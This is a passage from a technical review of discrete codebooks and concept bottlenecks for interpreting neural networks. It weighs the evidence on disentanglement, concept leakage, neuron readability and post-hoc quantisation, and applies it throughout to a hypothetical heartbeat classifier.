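Eaton and colleagues attribute the result to the training objective and the encoder. The model learns to rebuild the whole image from all its codes, so it doesn't have to assign an object to a single code. The encoder is also deep enough for every code to depend on the whole image. Water could therefore affect several codes, and a single code could reflect both water and the inventory. They suggest adding a training objective that ties codes to meaningful things.

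The first part of this explanation applies to any VQ-VAE trained for reconstruction, including one for heartbeats. The second part depends on the receptive field. If each code depends only on its own 25 time steps, it can't describe a wave elsewhere in the beat, and a person looking for a common pattern has much less signal to search. The speech codes are closer to this case than the IRIS codes are, which may be one reason so many of the speech codes matched phonemes.

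The study covers one agent in one game. It shows that a discrete codebook does not always produce readable codes, but it provides little evidence of how often a heartbeat codebook would fail. ProtoQuant, whose codes describe parts of bird photographs, also had only moderate purity, although its codebook was not trained for reconstruction.

### Codes read in combination

If an object is spread over several codes, a person might understand the combination even when each code is unclear on its own. Eaton and colleagues tested this with pairs of codes that often occurred together. In images that contained both codes of a pair, each code was extremely consistent in what it highlighted.

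The pairs were too rare to be useful. Codes 344 and 424 had the highest rate of co-occurrence, at about 18% of their average number of uses, but all of these cases came from one episode of the game, in which successive images look much alike. The two best pairs each appeared in about 0.1% of images. A codebook of 512 codes also has 130,816 possible pairs, so interpreting pairs loses the small vocabulary that made codes attractive.

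Yang and colleagues reverse the procedure by starting with a concept and looking for the codes that go with it. Their masking experiment, described earlier, showed that codes chosen by saliency cover much of what identifies an object. They also applied the method to a text-to-image model to test whether it associates doctors with a particular skin colour or gender.

In one study, researchers generated 10,000 images each of "a black doctor in the hospital" and "a white doctor in the hospital", and trained a classifier that could tell them apart from the codes alone with 99.95% accuracy. They used saliency to select ten codes for each group, then counted these codes in 2,000 images generated from the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital". Codes from the "white" set appeared 8.55 times per image on average, and codes from the "black" set 2.32 times. In a similar test for gender, the averages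 were 8.27 for "male" codes and 3.43 for "female" codes.

Yang and colleagues report that the neutral prompt consistently produced white male doctors, so the direction of the result is right. But the ratio of nearly four to one does not measure the size of the bias, because the "white" set may contain more of the codes that are common in all images. Counting both sets in the images with known labels would show how much of the difference comes from this. Yang and colleagues also counted each code separately, ignoring which codes occur together and how they are arranged, so the method links groups of codes to a concept without explaining how the codes combine.

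The same paper describes a way to search for whole arrangements of codes. It uses the Gumbel-Softmax method to adjust the codes in one region of an image, such as a bird's head, until the classifier assigns a high probability to another species. In the published examples, the beak and colours gradually change to those of the new species while the rest of the image stays the same. The result is a picture instead of a list of numbers, but it shows only one arrangement that produces a high probability for the new species, and there may be many others.

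Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, found that meaning can lie in how often codes occur. Liu fitted a codebook of eight codes to V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, without changing the network. The experiments compared pairs of action categories that differed in grip, object shape or movement timing. Only five of the eight codes were used, and all five could occur in videos of many kinds, but their frequencies differed between the categories.

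These differences were statistically significant but small. The mutual information between code and category, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was between 0.036 and 0.117 bits. Telling two categories apart takes at most 1 bit, so the codes provided roughly 4–12% of the possible information. Liu instead compares the figures with the 3 bits that eight codes can carry. If there were only two codes, each favouring one of two equally common categories, the same amounts of information would let someone guess the category correctly 61–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Liu writes that a symbol has no intrinsic meaning, and that researchers have to establish one by checking which conditions consistently produce it. An explanation that pointed to just one of these codes would give very little information about the action in the video.

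### How tangled ordinary neurons are

Codes with imperfect meanings could still be an improvement if the features of ordinary networks are much harder to read. Many researchers have believed that they are because of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Tamkin and colleagues present their codebooks partly as a remedy for superposition. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the problem is smaller than researchers had thought.

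*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) examines neurons in image and language models, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons gradually coming to detect related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

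The 90% figure depends on how one counts meanings. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether it has one meaning or several depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Codes avoid part of this difficulty because they have no weak activations, but someone still has to decide whether "large spike" and "widened spike" count as one meaning.

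*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how millions of them work together.

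*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, reports more systematic tests. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model. A second model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage of text, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The paper also reports that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

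Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, which seem unrelated. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

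In the finite-state machine comparison between codes and neurons, precision depends only on what activates a unit, not on the unit's effect. A neuron that is active in several states might still have a consistent effect on the next digit, just as states that share a code usually lead to similar predictions. The machine's states were also arbitrary numbers with randomly chosen successors. Cammarata found that image models with fewer neurons grouped related things together, such as different kinds of car, but states 40 and 18 have no such relationship for a network to use. The gap in precision between codes (97.1%) and neurons (70.5%) may therefore be larger than it would be on realistic data.

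Tamkin and colleagues made a similar comparison on ordinary text, where the codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons. However, they first chose codes with simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, and then wrote search rules to match those patterns. They acknowledge that this favours the codes.

Codes still have one clear advantage, which is that there are fewer of them to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, but a sparse description can still include many neurons. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this leaves 320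 active neurons in each layer for each token. That study applied the same limit on loss to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A heartbeat described by eight codes is far easier to inspect, provided that the codes mean something.

None of these neuron studies examined a heartbeat classifier, and a small network trained on one narrow task may behave differently from a large language model. But the studies weaken the argument that a hospital needs codes because ordinary features are unreadable. The hospital could instead keep its raw-signal classifier and try to describe the neurons in it, which would avoid any loss of accuracy from the codebook.

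The prediction test of Tigges and colleagues could help it choose. One cardiologist would describe each code after looking at some of the training segments assigned to it, and another would use the descriptions to predict which new segments get that code. They could do the same for the neurons of the raw-signal classifier. The new segments should include near misses as well as random ones, since even a description as vague as "a large spike" would distinguish a QRS complex from a flat stretch of signal.

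## Training constraints that tie codes to meaningful factors

Eaton and colleagues concluded from the game-playing agent that codes need an extra training objective to become meaningful. Researchers have tried several additions, including grids of values, assumptions about what varies and what stays constant, limits on information, and concepts that people name in advance. In each case the gain could come from the discreteness or from the addition, and only some of the experiments separate the two effects.

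### What unlabelled data leaves open

In a disentangled representation, each part varies with one factor in the data. For a heartbeat, one number might vary with the height of the QRS spike and another with its width. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

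A simple case shows why. Suppose that height $h$ and width $w$, after rescaling, are independent and each follow a standard bell curve. Now define two new numbers:

$$u = \frac{h + w}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{h - w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Like $h$ and $w$, $u$ and $v$ are independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that takes $u$ and $v$ can draw exactly the same heartbeats, equally often, as one that takes $h$ and $w$. It is therefore impossible to tell from unlabelled data, however much there is, which pair is the right one, even though any change in height alters both $u$ and $v$. By the theorem, infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density.

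The theorem concerns continuous factors, but discrete ones have a similar problem. Suppose beats are tall or short and wide or narrow, and all four combinations are equally common. A model could use one binary code for height and another for width, or it could replace the width code with one that is on for beats that are tall and wide or short and narrow. Both pairs of codes describe every beat completely and have four equally common combinations, so discreteness alone doesn't favour the readable pair, height and width.

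Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 continuous models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. But the theorem doesn't rule out success when a method's assumptions happen to fit the data, so the usefulness of the constraints below depends on how well their assumptions fit.

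### Building codes from a grid of values

Latent quantisation assumes that the data come from a neat combination of factors. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) uses scalar quantisation, in which each dimension of the encoder's output has its own short list of learned values. With two dimensions and ten values each, 20 learned numbers define 100 codes. Changing one number changes ten codes, so it helps the decoder if a value has the same meaning in all of them. The method also uses unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that favours simple relationships between codes and images.

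The main measure is modularity, which is high if each latent dimension carries information about only one factor. Suppose there are two factors, and one dimension removes 60% of the uncertainty about the first and 20% about the second. The first factor's share of the total is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Rescaling so that an even split scores 0 gives $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$. A second measure, from an older framework called DCI, uses decision trees to predict the factors and checks how close each dimension comes to being used for only one factor. The table shows averages over four image datasets. The β-VAE is a continuous VAE with a stronger penalty on the information in its latent variables.

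| Model | Modularity | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder (continuous) | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| β-VAE (continuous) | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| VQ-VAE with strong weight decay | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Grid without weight decay | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Grid with strong weight decay | 0.76 | 0.59 |

An ordinary VQ-VAE did no better than the β-VAE, so a well-chosen constraint on continuous features can achieve as much as vector quantisation alone. Weight decay raised the scores of both discrete models by 0.10 to 0.15. Replacing the VQ-VAE's codebook with a grid added 0.05 to 0.07 on modularity and 0.16 to 0.21 on the DCI measure. The grid therefore helped more than weight decay on DCI but less on modularity.

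This ablation is fairly thorough, but the VQ-VAE had 512 codes available at each position and the grid had only ten values, so part of the grid's advantage may come from having fewer options. The ablation also doesn't compare continuous autoencoders with and without the strong weight decay, which would show whether the weight decay needs discrete codes to work.

The test images suit the method because their factors take discrete values and the images contain almost no noise. Hsu and colleagues worry that they may have overfitted their assumptions to such benchmarks, and write that they don't understand why the method works so well. Modularity was 0.95 on 3D renderings of simple shapes but 0.61 on images from a real robot. Heartbeats would probably be harder still, since the height of a spike varies continuously and recordings are noisy.

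In a follow-up study, *Tripod*, Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) combined the grid with two other constraints, one that encourages independence between the latent dimensions and one that limits how they interact in the decoder. Combining existing versions of the three brought no significant benefit, but after the researchers adapted each one, the combination set a new record on four image benchmarks. Removing any of the three made the results worse.

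#### Boundaries that exist in the data

A model can partly avoid the impossibility result by recovering only the interval each factor lies in, not its exact value. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) prove that this is possible if the factors' density has sudden jumps at fixed thresholds, even if the factors aren't independent. Suppose that QRS widths were common up to some threshold and suddenly rare above it, whatever the height of the spike. The jump would survive any smooth, invertible distortion of the data, so a model could find it and use it as the boundary between "normal" and "wide".

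This result doesn't help with the bell curves in the example above, because they have no jumps. It doesn't apply to an ordinary VQ-VAE either, whose boundaries lie halfway between codes that training has placed to reduce reconstruction error. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a training criterion called Cliff. It rewards steep changes in the density of each latent variable and penalises changes whose location depends on the other variables. Cliff did better than the comparison methods on all the paper's disentanglement benchmarks. It constrains continuous variables, and the discrete values come from the thresholds it finds.

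### Separating content from style

Another assumption is that content changes within a sample while style stays the same. In a handwritten phone number, for example, the digits (content) change from place to place while the ink colour (style) doesn't. Across many phone numbers, the same ten digits recur in different colours. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses these patterns to separate content from style without labels for either.

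Their model, V3, cuts each sample into fragments, such as single digits. The encoder gives each fragment a content vector, which a small codebook quantises, and a continuous style vector. The decoder needs both to rebuild the fragment. Four loss terms then enforce the expected pattern. The first requires content to vary more within a sample than the average content varies across samples:

$$L_{\text{content}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{r\, V_{\text{across}}}\right)$$

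Each $V$ is an average distance between vectors, and $r$ is the target for the ratio $V_{\text{within}}/V_{\text{across}}$. If $V_{\text{within}}$ is 3, $V_{\text{across}}$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 15, the ratio is 6 and the loss is $1 - 6/15 = 0.6$. The loss falls to zero once the ratio reaches 15. The other terms require style to vary more across samples than within them, content to vary more than style within a sample, and style to vary more than content across samples.

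To check what the codes mean, Wu and colleagues matched each code to a content label and measured how often the match was right. They compared V3 with two models that have the same architecture, including the codebook, but different constraints. One limits the information that content and style share. The other swaps content and style between fragments, decodes the result, encodes it again and penalises any change (a "cycle" loss).

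| Content | Labels | Codes | V3 (%) | Shared-information limit (%) | Cycle loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in phone numbers | 10 | 10 | 89.2 | 40.9 | 71.0 |
| | | 20 | 99.7 | 25.6 | 89.6 |
| Pitches of instruments | 12 | 12 | 99.8 | 13.8 | 27.5 |
| | | 24 | 92.9 | 29.4 | 28.5 |
| Actions of cartoon characters | 9 | 18 | 98.5 | 38.3 | 82.0 |
| Digits on house numbers | 10 | 20 | 47.6 | 26.0 | 20.1 |
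| Phonemes in speech | 39 | 80 | 24.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 |

All three models are discrete, so V3's advantage must come from its constraints. The advantage is large on instrument notes, where V3's 12 codes match the 12 pitches almost perfectly. But extra codes can hide the difference. With 40 codes for the ten digits in phone numbers, both V3 and the cycle-loss model reached 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues used an ablation to separate the effects of V3's four loss terms. They measured how well similarity between content vectors retrieves fragments with the same label. Removing the first term lowered this score from 83.2% to 43.8% on phone numbers and from 89.9% to 19.2% on instrument notes. Removing the term that compares content and style within a sample raised the score to 96.3% on phone numbers but lowered it to 26.0% on notes. Wu and colleagues didn't test V3 with continuous content vectors, so it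 isn't known whether the constraints need a codebook.

The results are much weaker on real recordings and photographs. On house numbers, V3 usually failed to learn the digits 8 and 9, which are rare in the data. Wu and colleagues used transcripts to cut speech recordings at phoneme boundaries, but the codes still matched the right phoneme only a quarter of the time. The VQ-VAE of van den Oord and colleagues was right about twice as often without such constraints, though it had more codes. The comparison suggests that the constraints don't solve the problem for speech, but it doesn't show that they did harm, because the two studies cut the speech differently.

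For heartbeats, a sample could be one patient's recording and a fragment one beat. Content would then be the type of beat, and style would be whatever comes from the patient's body and the electrode placement. The assumption fails for any abnormality present in every beat of a recording, since the constraints would treat it as part of the patient's style. Most beats are also normal, so content would often hardly vary within a recording, and the rarest arrhythmias could have the same problem as the 8 and the 9.

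### Letting people choose the level of detail

The right number of codes depends on what someone needs to know. A nurse who sorts recordings into normal and abnormal needs fewer distinctions than a cardiologist who has to name the arrhythmia. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) train a series of models whose codes differ in level of detail, and let a person choose between them.

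Peng and colleagues' encoder draws a code at random, with probabilities that fall with squared distance, as in the radio classifier described earlier. Training rewards correct labels and accurate reconstructions, and penalises the entropy of the choice, a measure of its uncertainty. In the two-code example, the encoder output $(0.8, 0.1)$ gave the codes probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, an entropy of 0.89 bits. An output of $(0, 0)$ would give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, an entropy of 0.13 bits. Peng and colleagues gradually increase the penalty during training, saving copies of the model as they go. As the penalty grows, the model uses fewer codes, probably because codes that lie close together make the choice uncertain. On a dataset of clothing images, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses eventually shared one code.

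#### The user study

Peng and colleagues recruited 80 people online and split them into four groups of 20. Each person chose which of four saved versions of a model would be best for sorting clothes into tops, shoes and other items. The right answer was a version with an intermediate level of detail. One group saw pictures decoded from the codes of the entropy-limited model, and another saw only a graph of its reconstruction error.

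Of those who saw the pictures, 55% chose correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the graph. Guessing would have given 25%. The graph was misleading here because many people chose the version with the lowest error, which was too detailed for the task.

The other two groups saw the same kinds of display for a different discrete model, and only 10% chose correctly with either display. Showing people a picture of each code therefore does not guarantee that they will understand the codebook. In this model, the penalty made the choice of code more random without reducing the number of codes, so each code could stand for almost anything and its picture became blurry.

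An ablation suggests that the entropy penalty is the main cause. For $K$ codes, the alternative "complexity" penalty on a single choice equals $\log_2 K$ minus its entropy, so it favours uncertain choices, the opposite of the entropy penalty. In the two-code example, it would be 0.11 bits for the uncertain choice and 0.87 bits for the confident one. When Peng and colleagues used it in the first model, the model lost most of its advantage in learning new tasks from a few examples. On a task with 20 classes of photographs and one labelled example per class, accuracy was at most about 14%, compared with about 38% under the entropy penalty. They didn't repeat the user study with this version.

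The study doesn't give a best number of codes. For telling all ten kinds of clothing apart, the most detailed version was the right choice, and 70–90% of people found it whichever display they used. Peng and colleagues also found that describing each image with two or four codes instead of one improved reconstruction but made it harder to learn new tasks from little data. Methods that build meaning from combinations of codes, as the grid does, may have the same problem. A continuous β-VAE did better than the discrete models when there were plenty of labels and 1,010 species to distinguish.

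This is still some of the best evidence that people can use a codebook, since it measures a decision instead of a preference. But the participants chose a model for a task and didn't have to understand why it made a particular prediction. None of them saw pictures from a continuous model, either. The result doesn't show that an explanation in terms of codes would help a cardiologist check a diagnosis.

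### Named concepts and the information that leaks through them

The most direct way to give a code a meaning is to choose the meaning first. A concept bottleneck model scores each input on concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and then predicts the class from those scores. If each score is 0 or 1, the scores form a discrete bottleneck in which every position corresponds to a named concept.

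A real-valued concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. For example, a network might give one species a "curved beak" score of 0.81 and another 0.86. A reader would see two birds with curved beaks, but the classifier could use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this concept leakage. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *Glance Nets*, describe an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues trained two concepts to detect the handwritten digits 4 and 5. The two scores could then be used to predict whether other digits were odd or even, with much better accuracy than guessing. Marconato and colleagues argue that better labels for 4 and 5 wouldn't help, because the leakage occurs on digits that weren't in the training data. They propose detecting and rejecting such inputs.

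Making the scores binary removes the difference between 0.81 and 0.86, but information can still leak through the pattern of zeros and ones. Identifying one of 200 species takes less than 8 bits, and 112 binary concepts can hold up to 112 bits.

#### The audit of bird concepts

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured leakage in practice. CUB, the standard dataset for concept bottlenecks, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked which concepts they could see in each photograph, but most researchers use a version that gives every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels, decided by majority vote. The two versions agree on only about 82% of labels.

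To get a reference point, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' answers for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of species. A model that scored much higher using its concepts would probably be relying on other information too, though 37.5% isn't a strict limit because the answers contain mistakes.

They then trained simple linear classifiers to predict the species from each model's concept scores, first as real numbers and then as binary values. The concept embedding model (CEM) gives its final classifier a vector for each concept as well as a score. The "local" model can use only small patches of the photograph for each concept and learns the concepts without training on species.

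| Concept labels | Model | Model's own accuracy (%) | From real-valued scores (%) | From binary scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list per photograph | Concept bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| | Local | – | 25.2 | 21.8 |
| One list per species | Concept bottleneck | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| | Local | – | 42.8 | 46.0 |

Binary scores stopped some of the leakage when the labels described individual photographs. Accuracy fell by 13 points for the CEM, to about the reference level, and by 5 points for the ordinary concept bottleneck, which stayed well above that level. When all photographs of a species shared the same labels, binary scores made almost no difference, because the network can recognise the species from any cue and then output the scores that identify it.

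With labels for each photograph, the CEM's predictions were 15 points more accurate than its real-valued scores alone could support, because the final classifier also uses the vectors. A person who reads only the scores would therefore miss part of the reason for a prediction.

#### What reduced the leakage

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the model at a time, using the species-level labels. The size of the image area used to detect each concept mattered most. Binary scores identified 72.6% of species when the network could use the whole image, 46.0% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, 31.8% with 17 × 17 and 12.6% with 9 × 9. Very small patches also made concept detection less accurate, because a wing pattern doesn't fit into one. Training the 33-pixel model on species as well as concepts raised species accuracy from 46.0% to 55.3%, but lowered concept accuracy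 from 90.4% to 70.6%.

This ablation separates the effect of discreteness from that of the added constraint better than any of the others, and the constraint matters more. In these experiments, going from real-valued to binary scores changed accuracy by at most about 7 points, while limiting the patch size changed it by up to 60. Saralajew and colleagues caution that swapping the network may have changed more than the patch size. The finding also bears on Hahn and colleagues' suggestion to train the encoder and classifier together, since joint training could make the codes carry more information about the class but represent less recognisable patterns.

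Small patches didn't ensure that the model used the right part of the bird. With one list of concept labels per species, the highest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict what the body looked like. Labelling each photograph separately gave a better balance, with 59% for the head and 46% for the body. In another test, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the CEM's concept scores by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

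A hospital that wanted a code for "widened QRS complex" could make the same mistake by deriving the labels from each patient's diagnosis. The code might then respond to the P wave, or to anything else that often accompanies the diagnosis, and still match the labels almost every time. Labelling individual beats would reduce this risk. The blurring test can also be adapted to heartbeats by narrowing the QRS complex in a recording, leaving the rest of the signal unchanged, and checking whether the code switches off.

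## Codebooks fitted to a classifier that is already trained

A hospital with a good raw-signal classifier may not want to replace it with one that takes codes as input. The new classifier could be less accurate, and its explanations would describe a different model. The hospital could instead keep its classifier, record the activations (the numbers that the inner layers compute for each heartbeat) and train a codebook on those. The classifier's predictions would not change, whereas in Codebook Features and ProtoQuant the predictions depend on the codes.

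The drawback is that the codebook is no longer a bottleneck for the classifier. The classifier can use details that the codebook drops, and the codebook can contain patterns that the classifier does not use. These methods therefore need separate evidence that their codes matter to the classifier. The studies so far have used images, sound and text, but not heartbeats.

### Class-specific codebooks for images and sound

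*Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (PIQ; Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2023) gives each class its own section of the codebook. Suppose a classifier receives a 3 and an 8 drawn on top of each other and predicts 3. PIQ passes the activations from one of the classifier's later layers through a small "adapter" network. It replaces each resulting vector with the nearest code from the section for 3s, and a decoder turns these codes into a mask that highlights part of the image.

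For digits, the codebook has 256 codes for ten classes, or about 25 per class, and the activations form a 4 × 4 grid. The decoder therefore receives at most $16 \times \log_2 25 \approx 74$ bits about the image, through codes learned only from images that the classifier labelled 3. It has little ability to draw the 8, so it tends to highlight the 3. The user sees the highlighted image and doesn't need to interpret the codes.

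A weakness of PIQ is that its training targets do not depend on which part of the input the classifier used. For digits and sketches, the decoder learns to reproduce the whole object. For sound, the target is a spectrogram with the quiet parts removed, and for photographs it is an outline of the object from Segment Anything, a separate image segmentation model. If a classifier recognised canoes by the water around them, PIQ's training would still reward a mask that covered the canoe. Paissan and colleagues reply that PIQ does more than segment the image, because it starts from the classifier's activations. But those activations may include features that the classifier detected and did not rely on for its prediction.

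The numerical tests can't settle this, because they also reward drawing the whole object. "Fidelity-to-input" is the share of images for which the classifier gives the explanation the same class as the original. PIQ scored 98.0% on digits, 81.3% on clothing and 60.9% on sketches, while the next best method scored 96.6%, 68.3% and 26.4%. "Faithfulness" is the drop in the class probability when the explanation is subtracted from the image, and PIQ had the largest drop on all three datasets. All the images were clean and showed single objects on a plain background. An explanation that copied the whole image would have perfect fidelity, and subtracting it would leave nothing for the classifier to recognise.

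#### The user studies

Overlapping images are a better test, because an explanation that copies the input doesn't separate the two objects. Paissan and colleagues showed such images to groups of 16 to 23 people and asked them to rate each explanation from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The main alternatives were LIME and L2I ("Listen to Interpret"), a method originally designed for sound.

| Images | PIQ | Best other method |
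|---|---|---|
| Two digits, first set | 4.04 | 2.40 (L2I) |
| Two digits, second set | 3.95 | 2.13 (LIME) |
| Two items of clothing | 4.87 | 3.18 (L2I) |
| Digit on a clothing background | 4.78 | 3.23 (LIME) |
| Two sketches, equally strong | 2.60 | 2.35 (LIME) |
| Two sketches, 70% and 30% | 3.55 | 3.00 (LIME) |

On mixtures of everyday sounds, 22 listeners also preferred PIQ to L2I.

In the study with photographs, people liked PIQ much more than Grad-CAM, the gradient-based heatmap method, but were no better at using it to work out what the classifier had predicted. On images from ten ImageNet classes, 23 people gave PIQ an average rating of 3.63 and Grad-CAM 2.53. When asked to name the predicted class from the explanation, participants were right 86.1% of the time with PIQ and 88.0% with Grad-CAM. Paissan and colleagues point out that PIQ removes more of the background, which leaves fewer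 clues, and this is a reasonable explanation for the small difference in accuracy.

The competing methods have no codebook, but they also differ from PIQ in their training targets and decoders, so the ratings don't show how much the codes contributed. A decoder trained on the same targets without the quantisation step would be a more informative comparison.

### Changing codes and arguing with them

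In *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022) train a discrete VAE on the last hidden layer of a classifier for photographs of faces. Its code is a string of bits. They flip bits, decode the altered code into a new activation vector and pass it through the rest of the classifier to see whether the prediction changes. A separate network generates one face from the original activations and another from the altered ones, so that a person can compare them.

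The discrete VAE preserved most of the information the classifier needed. When reconstructed activations replaced the originals, accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.8% for "smiling", but from 85.2% to 80.3% for "big lips". Flipping changed the prediction for 98.9% of images on "smiling", 97.1% on "attractive" and 92.1% on "big lips".

These percentages are hard to interpret because Gat and colleagues describe the intervention both as a single flip and as a flip of the discrete representation. If flipping one bit reverses the prediction, that bit is clearly important. But if they invert the entire string, the result shows only that the opposite code leads to the opposite class, and doesn't identify any individual bit as a concept.

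A test with a planted bias is more convincing because the right answer is known. Gat and colleagues trained one "smiling" classifier on data in which most smiling people were women, and another on data in which most were men. The faces drawn for "smiling" looked feminine with the first classifier and masculine with the second. The method therefore revealed the bias without anyone naming gender as a concept in advance. However, the drawings looked much alike whichever photograph they started from, since the last layer contains little besides the label. They are therefore more useful for explaining what a classifier associates with a class than for explaining a single prediction.

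*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) explains a prediction through a debate between two agents. One argues for the class the classifier predicted and the other for the runner-up. As in PIQ, each class has its own codebook, and the agents take turns presenting codes from their own class's codebook. Each agent treats the other's code as support for the prediction if it raises the agent's confidence in that prediction, and as an attack if it lowers it. One agent can treat a code as support while the other treats the same code as an attack. The debate ends when the agents agree or when new codes add little to those already presented.

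This format suits close decisions, such as whether an animal's face belongs to a cat or a dog, because it shows evidence for both classes. Kori and colleagues report that the debates were more faithful to the classifiers than conventional explanation methods. But the agents use a second classifier, trained to give the same answers from codes, rather than the original classifier's own calculations, and they learn which codes to present by reinforcement learning. The second classifier may reach the same answer for a different reason, and the order of the arguments comes from the agents' training, not from steps in the original classifier's computation.

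### Codes between two layers of a language model

In text, the codes stand for groups of words. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, place a codebook between two layers of a trained language model. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, assigns each word's vector at layer 8 to one of 400 codes and trains a decoder to predict the vectors at layer 12 from the codes. An ordinary VQ-VAE would reconstruct the layer 8 vectors instead. Predicting a later layer is meant to make the codes keep the information the model carries forward.

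The encoder changes the vector only moderately, because at least half of its output is the original vector. During training, the method picks one of the five nearest codes at random, with closer codes more likely, so that more of the codebook stays in use.

To explain a prediction, Garg and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to find the most important word and look up its code. They then show the words from the training texts that most often received the same code. For the sentence "the acting is superb from everyone involved", these included "outstanding", "fantastic", "awesome" and "magnificent".

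#### Removing a code's direction

To test whether a code matters, they remove its direction from the vector that represents the whole sentence. If $x$ is the sentence vector and $v$ the code vector, the altered vector is

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

This subtracts the part of $x$ that points along $v$. A probe, a small network trained to predict the label from unaltered sentence vectors, then classifies the altered ones. The lower its accuracy, the more important the direction was.

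On film reviews with RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.878 to 0.059 with the codebook that predicted layer 12. It fell to 0.063 with a codebook that rebuilt layer 8 instead, so using two layers made almost no difference here. With directions from hierarchical clustering, it fell only to 0.627.

In a two-class task, a probe with no information about the review should be right about half the time. This probe's accuracy was only 0.059, so removing the code's direction must have reversed the evidence instead of erasing it.

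Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate of a sentence vector is 3 for every review, the second is 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, and the probe looks only at the sign of the second. A positive review is $(3, 2)$, and its code is $(1, 1)$. The formula subtracts $(2.5, 2.5)$ and leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, which the probe classifies as negative. A negative review $(3, -2)$ with the code $(1, -1)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$, which the probe classifies as positive. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Removing only the second coordinate would erase exactly the information about sentiment, but accuracy would fall only to chance level, about 50%. The test would therefore rank this removal below the one that also changed the first coordinate, which is the same for all reviews.

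The probe is also a new network, separate from the classifier. The altered vector never passes through layers 9 to 12 of the language model, so the test shows what the probe can predict from layer 8, not how the model uses that layer. Probe and classifier scores can differ widely. On AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted into four topics, the probe scored 0.728 with unaltered RoBERTa vectors, while a RoBERTa model trained on the same dataset in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.952.

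#### Wins and losses

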